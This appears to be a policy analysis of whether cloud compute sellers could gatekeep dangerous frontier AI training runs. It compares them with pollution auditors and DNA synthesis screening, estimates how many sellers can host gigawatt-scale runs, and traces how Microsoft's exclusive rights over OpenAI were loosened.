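Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. A plant could keep the same audit firm for at most three years, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

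Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants of the relevant class in two industrial regions. Half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
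- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on its accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared the same audit firms working under both systems at the same time, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its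 harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment did not vary the number of auditors, so it does not measure the effect of competition directly. It shows how much a gatekeeper's honesty can depend on how it is hired and paid, and on whether anyone checks its work. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from the effects of repeat measurements, better pay and bonuses. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence does not come from the randomized comparison.

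A government could hardly assign compute sellers to AI developers at random, because developers need particular hardware in particular amounts. It could more easily separate the safety check from the sale. If all sellers paid into a fund that assigned an independent auditor to each customer training a frontier model, a developer could not get a more lenient auditor by changing sellers. The check would still have an effect only if every seller, or a regulator, acted on a bad report, as the regulator did in Gujarat.

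### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic sequences to order for laboratories and biotechnology firms. A few customers might want to build a dangerous virus, so a company can prevent serious harm by refusing an order. The risk drew wide attention in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research association, recounts the episode.

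Three years later, five companies that claimed about 80% of global capacity formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, 2009). Members compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public reference databases. They also check the proteins the sequence could produce and the customer placing the order (Center for Genetics and Society, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*). In 2017, the screening covered double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, 2017). Like the compute thresholds in the know-your-customer proposals, a minimum length leaves smaller orders unchecked.

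By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts its coverage at roughly 80% of the industry, about the same share the five founders had claimed. Voluntary screening therefore spread to more companies as the industry grew, which counts against the idea that any increase in competition quickly destroys it. Membership does not prove that a company screens well, though, because a company must demonstrate its screening when it joins, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not test it again.

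Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well a company screens. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that screening accuracy is hard to assess because biological risks are so varied and their definitions so ambiguous. A consortium working group has built a prototype set of test sequences to help assess it.

*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists the cost of developing tools among the barriers to screening, and presents a shared tool to lower it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for compulsory screening, reports that such tools have since become cheap or free. Skilled staff still have to review the orders that the software flags, which costs more. But nearly all the DNA companies and customers interviewed for the paper named uncertainty as the biggest cost. Companies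 do not know how much screening is enough or whether they are spending more on it than their competitors. Compute sellers would face the same uncertainty if they set their own safety conditions and had no test set to compare results against.

There is little evidence that companies outside the consortium undercut its members. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. IFP gives the same figure for the share of the industry outside the consortium, so the two numbers may not be independent. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that US biotechnology companies increasingly buy cheap bulk DNA from China, where only one company has declared that it follows the US government's voluntary screening framework. Some other Chinese companies belong to the consortium and say they screen. Hovde and colleagues give no prices for screened and unscreened orders. They also argue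 that screening is a small part of operating costs, at least for specialised DNA, so Chinese companies are probably cheaper for other reasons.

The companies also do not all compete for the same orders. About four control much of the bulk market, while dozens of smaller ones specialise in long or complex sequences. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market of many small firms does not necessarily lead to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche. A specialist has more freedom to question an order when its customers cannot easily get the same product elsewhere.

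Government rules now support part of the voluntary system. A US executive order of May 2025 requires recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen. As of January 2026, no rule covered all US customers, and nobody formally checked whether screening was rigorous. In its response to the order, EBRC (2025) supported a policy to encourage comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening. The purchasing rule gives companies a commercial reason to screen, since they otherwise lose federally funded customers. A government that buys a lot of compute could put similar pressure on sellers, but an AI developer refused by one seller could still buy from another that did not want government business.

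### A market with a few very large buyers

The table compares these gatekeepers with compute sellers.

| Gatekeeper | Customers | Ease of switching | Who pays | How visible a lapse is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions stations | Millions of motorists | Easy | The motorist, at a fixed price | Rarely visible without an inspection |
| Credit rating agencies | Many bond issuers | Issuers can add Fitch but not escape Moody's or S&P | The issuer | Visible after years, if the issuer defaults |
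| Gujarat auditors | Hundreds of plants | Easy, until the experiment assigned auditors | The plant, or a central pool in the experiment | Rarely visible without repeat measurements |
| DNA synthesis companies | Many laboratories and firms | Easier for standard orders than for specialised ones | The customer | Rarely visible without a test order or an incident |
| Compute sellers | A handful of frontier developers | Slow and costly, easier for developers already on several clouds | The developer | Large contracts often become public, but the checks behind them do not |

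Compute sellers differ from garages most in the size of their customers. A garage that fails one car risks losing some repair work, whereas a compute seller that refuses a frontier developer could lose a contract as large as SpaceX's with Anthropic. A single customer can therefore put far more pressure on a compute seller than on a garage, so the small effect in New York may understate the effect in compute. But compute sellers also make far fewer decisions. The average New York station tested about 600 cars a year, while a compute seller's senior managers and lawyers can spend weeks on a single frontier contract. That gives them more chance to notice a danger, although they also know exactly what refusing would cost.

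The small number of contracts also makes the effect hard to measure. Bennett and colleagues needed millions of tests to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers could not detect a similar change among a few dozen compute contracts, even if every seller published its reasons. The New York effect may have the same direction in compute, but its size does not carry over.

The comparison with car testing is stronger when a developer can easily switch providers. A developer deciding where to place its next training run is like an ordinary motorist, who can go elsewhere after a failed test. A developer in the middle of a run is more like the owner of a luxury car, who is less likely to do so. Competition should therefore weaken a seller's checks most when a contract is being negotiated, and less once the developer is using the seller's compute.

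The gatekeepers in these industries, like compute sellers, normally earn their money from the customers they are supposed to check. But in New York and Gujarat, the law requires the test or audit, and a dishonest gatekeeper can lose its licence. New York revoked the licences of 66 stations in 2010 and suspended 109 more, yet some stations still cheated. A US compute seller usually breaks no rule if it asks a domestic developer nothing about safety, so it has even less reason to resist pressure from a customer. DNA companies are a better comparison on this point because most of their screening is also voluntary.

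A disaster caused by a compute seller's lapse would probably be easier to trace than smog from a badly tested car, though the lapse itself might stay hidden for years. There are so few frontier developers that the public often knows which company supplies each one. Fear for its reputation could therefore restrain a compute seller more than it restrains a garage. Hovde and colleagues report a similar fear in the DNA industry, where company representatives think even a near miss could damage every provider. But when damage falls on the whole industry, each company has less reason to pay for caution, because its rivals' mistakes can hurt it just as badly as its own.

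Companies can also lose business to competitors over misconduct if their other customers object to it. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research on corporate misconduct in general. The research found that companies did worse in their product markets after misconduct, but the effect was significant only for those facing competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. A hyperscaler has many ordinary business customers who could leave if it knowingly hosted a dangerous developer, while a neocloud that rents most of its chips to two or three AI developers has few customers who would object.

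## How many sellers can host a frontier training run

In the model of refusal, n is the number of sellers with both the hardware and the free capacity for a dangerous run. It is far smaller than the number of companies that rent out AI chips, and it depends on the size of the run and how soon the developer needs to start.

### From a few chips to a gigawatt

A customer that wants a modest number of AI chips has many sellers to choose from. Besides Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and SpaceX, they include CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale, Nebius, Fluidstack and Firmus. Some of these companies run small sites. Firmus's Melbourne site, for example, has 18,400 chips and 41 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced by Globaia (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, has the best public data on the size of AI data centres, which it estimates from satellite images, permits and company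 statements.

A list of sellers also overstates how many independent choices a developer has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI's list of sites gives Microsoft as the user of CoreWeave's Helios site and of an Nscale site in Sines, Portugal. While Microsoft is renting those chips, a developer it has turned away cannot get them from the neoclouds. The neoclouds may not know which developers end up using their chips.

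Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated even as new sellers have appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta's share was not available to rent because it had no cloud business.

Far fewer companies can offer 100 to 300 megawatts at one site. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave each own the chips at a US site at least that large. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, has 262 megawatts and the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026). Fluidstack may be a seventh seller. Epoch's earlier list gave it as the owner of the chips at Lake Mariner, but the site now carries Anthropic's name. Lake Mariner grew from 42 to 210 megawatts at the end of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data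 centers updates* (2026). Alibaba and Huawei have sites of this size in China, which a US developer is unlikely to use.

Only three sellers have a site near one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The table lists the five largest operating sites in Epoch AI's newest estimates, which cover the power available to the computing hardware and exclude cooling. Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Cursor makes coding software.

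| Site | Owner of the chips | Power (megawatts) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Atlanta site could therefore have almost 900 megawatts, which would make Microsoft a fourth seller at this scale. The same ranking, updated on 6 November, put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. Microsoft should join the group in any case, since Epoch projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin site will be the largest in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts.

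Some frontier training runs need less than a gigawatt. The 60,000 H100 chips in Heim and colleagues' example needed 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. At the same utilisation, the Denton site could do it in about three weeks. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 had the most computing power of any site in early 2025 and now has about a fifth as much as Colossus 2. A seller with a mid-sized site can therefore host a run that would have been at the frontier a year or two ago. A developer that wants to use much more computing power than its rivals has three or four sellers to ask.

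### Who has room for another customer

Every site in the table already has a user. Epoch names no user for some smaller sites, but those sites may still be full. Its general list left the Denton site's user blank, for example, but its page on that site names OpenAI as the likely user.

When large blocks of capacity come free, other buyers take them. OpenAI and Oracle gave up plans for six more buildings at Abilene, and Microsoft leased the sites and their 700 megawatts of power, according to a list of AI data centres kept by Lockwood. In April 2026, the head of a cloud infrastructure company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", as Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports.

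SpaceX was an exception that spring. An analyst quoted in Axios's *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* said it had built more capacity at Colossus 1 than users of its chatbot, Grok, ever needed. The article also cites a report that xAI was getting only 11% of the potential out of its chips, though it was unclear how much of the shortfall came from weak demand. In May, SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic.

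SpaceX is also the seller most likely to have room for a very large customer in 2027. Colossus 2 is still growing, and once the initial periods of SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic expire in January and March, either side can end them with 90 days' notice. A developer that needed several hundred megawatts at once in late 2026 probably had at most one seller to choose from.

### Many sellers and too little compute

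Anthropic confirmed the shortage in its October 2026 IPO prospectus, writing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers had run into usage limits and outages.

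Prices also suggest that spare capacity is limited. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% so far that year. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, SpaceX's finance chief said that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. If there were plenty of spare capacity, competition would probably have pushed prices well below that level.

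Yet the same Epoch article estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest was also in use. Google and Meta use many chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, while other companies run smaller or openly available models. Much of this compute is also spread over sites too small for a frontier run. Power, chips and construction time limit the total supply however many companies share it, so extra sellers do not help a refused developer if their data centres are full.

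Developers respond to the shortage by buying early. Anthropic links its recent financial results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has placed orders that extend well beyond that. Its payments to Microsoft start in November 2026, its first chips from AMD arrive in 2027, and one group of orders for Google's AI chips (TPUs) covers deliveries from 2028 to 2031. When Anthropic needs extra compute at short notice, it usually pays more per unit.

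An order does not guarantee that the compute will arrive on time, as the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes points out in Lauricella's interview *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. He distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits and is running. Local opposition, a late grid connection or slow construction can each delay a site. Anthropic would then have to limit usage, make new customers wait or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. Even a project that goes well takes time. The Denton site, a former bitcoin mine, took about 20 months from the start of conversion work to reach 262 megawatts.

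The number of sellers therefore depends heavily on when the developer needs the compute. If a seller cut off a frontier developer tomorrow, the developer probably could not replace a large site for many months, so the shortage gives sellers a lot of power over developers' current operations. Sellers have much less power over developers' plans, because a developer refused a contract for 2028 could approach most of the companies named above, including some that have not yet built a suitable site. Anthropic had placed large orders with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda by the time of its prospectus.

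A seller that refuses a customer during a shortage can easily find another buyer for a few thousand chips. It is less certain of finding one for a gigawatt of capacity, because very few companies could afford to take over such a contract.

### Where developers train and where they serve users

A new compute seller does not always add a new place to train frontier models. Anthropic took Colossus 1 mainly to serve users, while SpaceX kept Colossus 2 to train its own next model, Grok 5, and let Anthropic use only part of it, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

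However, capacity for serving users indirectly helps with training, because a developer that rents new chips for its users can move other chips from serving to training. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% on training, research and the company's own use of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research and development alone, which is inconsistent with the $8.95 billion total. Both accounts put the cost of serving customers at about $2.4 billion, so research and training took the larger share in both.

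Research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a higher share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch, describe the final run as only the last step in a long and expensive exploration. If research takes half of a developer's compute over a year, and the final run takes less than half of that, the run accounts for less than a quarter of the year's compute, though its share may be larger while it is under way.

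This lets a developer get around a refusal without finding a new seller. Suppose Oracle objected to a training run at Abilene but still allowed OpenAI to serve users from there. OpenAI could train at Microsoft's Atlanta site instead and move some of that site's user traffic to Abilene. The swap would take time and engineering effort, and Atlanta is smaller, but OpenAI would not need any more chips. Oracle could stop the run only if every other seller that already rents OpenAI a large enough site also refused it.

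Swapping is harder when the sites have different kinds of chips, because software written for one kind needs work before it runs well on another. Anthropic has already done much of that work and uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. A seller could prevent such swaps only by withdrawing all its compute, which would cost it far more than refusing one job.

### Sellers that depend on one or two developers

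The shortage makes developers depend on sellers, but some sellers also depend heavily on a few developers. In SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026, an unnamed customer provided 34.5% of revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's share of revenue may grow, because its monthly payment is due to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, up from $1.25 billion in the original agreement.

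That comes to about $37 billion a year. OpenAI, the other very large renter among the frontier developers, planned to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. If SpaceX refused to keep serving Anthropic, it could probably rent out the chips in smaller lots, but it would have a hard time finding a single customer of the same size.

Anthropic depends less on SpaceX than SpaceX does on Anthropic. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $782 billion to $807 billion in compute deals named in the prospectus, and those with SpaceX account for at most about 15% of that. Even Google would account for only about a third if it supplied all the TPUs on order for 2028 to 2031. These shares are rough because the totals combine guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates over different periods.

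Other sellers have built their largest sites around a single developer. In Epoch AI's list, Anthropic is the only user of all three Amazon sites, and OpenAI is the only user of all five US Stargate sites where Oracle owns the chips. Three of those five had no stated opening date. The owner of a half-finished data centre with one intended customer is in a weak position to refuse that customer, but some sellers depend on that customer more than others. Amazon has a vast retail business and millions of cloud customers, and its contract with Anthropic is worth at least $110 billion over ten years, or about $11 billion a year. Lambda, a neocloud, has promised Anthropic about $41 billion of capacity into 2034 and has far less other business.

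Some sellers would also lose money they have invested in the customer. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google and Broadcom, the chip designer that leases TPUs to Anthropic, have agreed to absorb part of the losses if certain payments stop. Google's guarantee covers data centres that Anthropic uses through Fluidstack, so if Google cut off its own supply and Anthropic defaulted as a result, Google could owe money on those sites too. In the earlier model, these investments and guarantees raise m, the cost of refusing.

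Dependence on a few developers could spread to the whole market. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration in Epoch AI's May article, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, so they use about 80% of that supply within five years. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, and such growth would need enormous investment. In such a market, a seller that refused one of the two would have little choice but to rent to the other.

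### Compute that no outside seller can refuse

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm train mainly on chips their companies own. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute each frontier developer used in December 2025, measured in equivalent H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Own company |
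| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Own company |
| SpaceX's AI arm | 615,000 | Own company |

The three developers that rely on their own companies' chips account for about 52% of the total, so outside sellers could withhold only about half of this compute. The share is uncertain because the estimate for Google DeepMind alone ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. The figures also include compute used for research and for serving users, so the share for training could differ. The split between renting and owning is not exact either, since Meta began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025.

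OpenAI still mostly rents compute under its Stargate programme. Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene site and could still refuse to host a training run there. At other planned sites, Epoch lists SoftBank or the Emirati company G42 as the owner. The programme therefore brings in new sellers, although each has built or planned its site for OpenAI. Planned capacity had reached about seven gigawatts by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

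Anthropic is going further towards running its own compute. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and places them in data centres that other companies operate for it. Its leases with Broadcom total about $161 billion before interest, roughly a fifth of the deals named in the prospectus. According to capefearadvisors, the data-centre company TeraWulf has recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028.

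Such an arrangement divides the role of a cloud company among several businesses. In one case, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, and the lenders depend on Anthropic's rent for repayment. A landlord provides the building and power. Any of these businesses might be able to interrupt Anthropic's work, but a lender has a strong interest in keeping the chips running and no engineers watching how they are used. A law that placed duties only on companies selling cloud services might not cover any of these businesses.

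## OpenAI's move from one cloud to many

OpenAI went from depending on one compute seller to using several, which makes it a useful case for testing whether competition weakens a seller's power to refuse service. Microsoft became its only cloud provider in 2019. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, Google and Amazon, and probably from CoreWeave.

News reports often call Microsoft's old position "exclusive" without separating training from sales. For the gatekeeping proposals, the important part is control over where OpenAI trained its models. Control over sales determined which clouds could offer customers the finished models, mainly through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use them.

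The table shows what Microsoft could block under each set of announced terms. A right of first refusal entitles its holder to be offered a customer's new business before any rival may take it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.

| Terms announced | Could Microsoft keep OpenAI from training on another cloud? | Could Microsoft keep OpenAI from selling through another cloud? |
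|---|---|---|
| July 2019, restated January 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| June 2024 | Yes, though it let Oracle add capacity as an extension of Azure | Yes |
| January 2025 | Only by taking new work itself, and it approved some outside capacity in advance | Yes, for the API |
| October 2025 | No | For the API until AGI, except for US national security customers |
| April 2026 | No | No, but products normally launch first on Azure |

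### The exclusive years

GeekWire reported that OpenAI started working with Azure in 2016 and had also used Google's cloud before Microsoft's first investment. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". Microsoft (2019) wrote that the two companies would build a platform in Azure to train and run increasingly advanced models, and that the platform would adhere to their shared principles on ethics and trust. Neither company mentioned a right for Microsoft to stop a training run that broke those principles.

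When Microsoft invested again in January 2023, it said that Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, would power all of OpenAI's work across research, products and the API (Microsoft, 2023). Under that wording, OpenAI could not train models on another cloud without Microsoft's consent.

Microsoft might not have been able to use this position to prevent a run altogether. A customer that promises to buy from only one seller usually expects that seller to supply it. If Microsoft had refused, OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft had broken their agreement and that OpenAI was free to buy elsewhere. The companies did not address that situation in their announcements. Even so, a refusal would at least have caused a serious delay, because OpenAI would have faced a legal dispute and a long search for capacity.

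OpenAI first got capacity outside Microsoft's cloud through a deal that included Microsoft. In June 2024, Oracle (2024) announced that it was working with Microsoft and OpenAI to extend the Azure AI platform to Oracle's cloud and give OpenAI additional capacity. Oracle offered clusters of up to 64,000 Nvidia chips suited to training large language models, but OpenAI still trained its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud, The Decoder reported. Microsoft presumably could have declined to take part, so adding Oracle as a second seller did not give OpenAI a way to bypass Microsoft.

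### The right of first refusal

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an agreement in which OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure and Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity became a right of first refusal. GeekWire reported that this change cleared the way for the $500 billion Stargate programme, which OpenAI, Oracle and others announced the same day. Microsoft joined Stargate as a technology partner but did not invest equity, according to Data Center Dynamics.

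Microsoft could use its right of first refusal to win work that would otherwise go to Oracle, but if it turned the work down, OpenAI could buy the capacity elsewhere, as heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* explained. The right therefore gave Microsoft no power to block a training run across the whole market. If Microsoft had declined a run because it thought the run too dangerous to host, OpenAI could have offered the same run to a competitor. To keep the run off other clouds, Microsoft would have had to accept the order and then fail to deliver, which would probably have breached the contract.

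In the earlier model of refusal, q is the chance that all the other capable sellers refuse. While the exclusive contract held, q was close to 1 because OpenAI could not lawfully ask anyone else. Under the right of first refusal, Microsoft's refusal would stop a run only if Oracle and every other seller with enough capacity also refused.

Microsoft added that it had approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI would not have needed approval if it had already been free to build where it liked, so exclusivity had evidently been a real limit. As announced, the approval covered a general category of capacity and did not depend on what OpenAI would train there. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to the API in the same agreement. Giving up some control over training but not over sales made sense for a company mainly concerned with revenue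 from finished models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to run services on Google's cloud, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft's right of first refusal was still in force, so either Microsoft had passed up the work or the right did not cover it. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the likely user of the Denton site, which would make CoreWeave a supplier too.

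Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would no longer have it and that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could still turn down work on its own machines, but it no longer had any announced right over OpenAI's purchases from other sellers.

The October terms included a limit on computing power, but it applied to Microsoft. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, Microsoft's models would have to stay within compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The terms also allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, which the announcement did not define. Once others have copied a model's weights, no compute seller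 can recall them.

### Amazon's deal and the April 2026 amendment

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion agreement with AWS, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips for some of its workloads, Foley reports. Two gigawatts is nearly twice the power of New Carlisle, Amazon's largest operating site.

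The deal also made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, even though Microsoft still had exclusive rights to the API. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the arrangement, in Foley's words, but took no legal action. Any dispute would have been about sales, because since October Microsoft had no announced right to object to OpenAI buying compute from Amazon.

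Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft announced that OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider, though Azure remains its primary cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is now non-exclusive. Foley points out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google, so Microsoft seems to have approved what OpenAI was already doing.

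The amendment ended the partnership's exclusivity for sales, though many reports presented it as the end of exclusivity in general. Neither company's terms covered where OpenAI may train, and Microsoft had lost its special rights over training six months earlier.

Microsoft could still decline to carry an OpenAI product. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley and The Next Web both take this to mean that either condition is enough for OpenAI to launch elsewhere. On their reading, if Microsoft turned down a product on safety grounds, OpenAI could launch it on another cloud.

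Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) explains that the amendment also removed the AGI clause, which would have ended the exclusive arrangement once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Next Web writes that Microsoft had to determine whether OpenAI had reached that point, but under OpenAI's October terms, OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify the declaration. Either way, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights over the API just as the models became most capable, so those rights would have been a poor basis for a safety check on the most powerful systems.

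### How quickly other sellers took the business

OpenAI had no shortage of willing sellers, and it added suppliers quickly once Microsoft loosened its terms. Oracle's part in Stargate became public the day Microsoft announced the right of first refusal. Google followed within months, and 13 months after the announcement, OpenAI's contracts with AWS had reached $138 billion.

Getting the compute took longer than signing the contracts. By late 2026, Oracle's Abilene site was running, but most of its other US Stargate sites had no stated opening date. OpenAI had only planned to buy its two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and it would have to adapt its software to those chips. If Microsoft had suddenly cut OpenAI off in January 2025, these contracts would not have replaced Azure that year.

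OpenAI also never had to replace Microsoft. It bought more from Azure while signing with others, and its $250 billion Azure commitment of October 2025 is larger than its AWS contracts. The deals show how easily a developer can find sellers when it wants more compute, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when its main seller withdraws existing capacity.

The most visible reason for letting other sellers in was capacity. Oracle presented its 2024 deal as a way to give OpenAI more computing capacity, and heise online noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained several times about having too little. Microsoft described its January 2025 approval of outside capacity as further support for OpenAI. As a large investor, Microsoft gained if OpenAI grew faster, even when some of that growth happened in Oracle's data centres.

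Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI may have been another reason. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion by early 2026 and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. This worried some investors, who doubted OpenAI's plans to become profitable. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. That is an outsider's interpretation, and the $250 billion order increased Microsoft's exposure.

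These are commercial reasons, so the case may overstate how quickly rivals would step in after a refusal on safety grounds. Oracle and Amazon had no warning from Microsoft when they signed. If Microsoft had publicly declined a run as too dangerous, Oracle's and Amazon's lawyers and directors would have asked why, and some sellers might have held back. But a rival could have suspected that Microsoft, which builds its own models, was using safety as an excuse to slow a competitor.

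### The joint safety board

Microsoft's clearest safety role was on the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company used it more widely. Staff documented in detail the risks they found and how they measured and addressed them, including the results of adversarial tests. The board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review before putting a model into a product.

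All of this took place after training. Microsoft wrote that it worked closely with OpenAI while OpenAI developed new models on Azure, but it referred readers to OpenAI's submission to the UK government for OpenAI's own risk practices. It did not describe any test that a training run had to pass to get compute. In the same document, Microsoft supported licensing the development of highly capable models, which suggests it expected governments to decide which runs should go ahead.

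Some evidence suggests that the joint committee, on which Microsoft sat, did more than approve whatever it received. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. The other two may have been rejected or may still have been awaiting review. If the committee had rejected them, this would show that a body including Microsoft had refused an OpenAI request, though only for features of an existing model.

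The same account describes the board's best-known failure, in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* on a similar breach involving an early version of ChatGPT. Tasha McCauley, another director, learned about it when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

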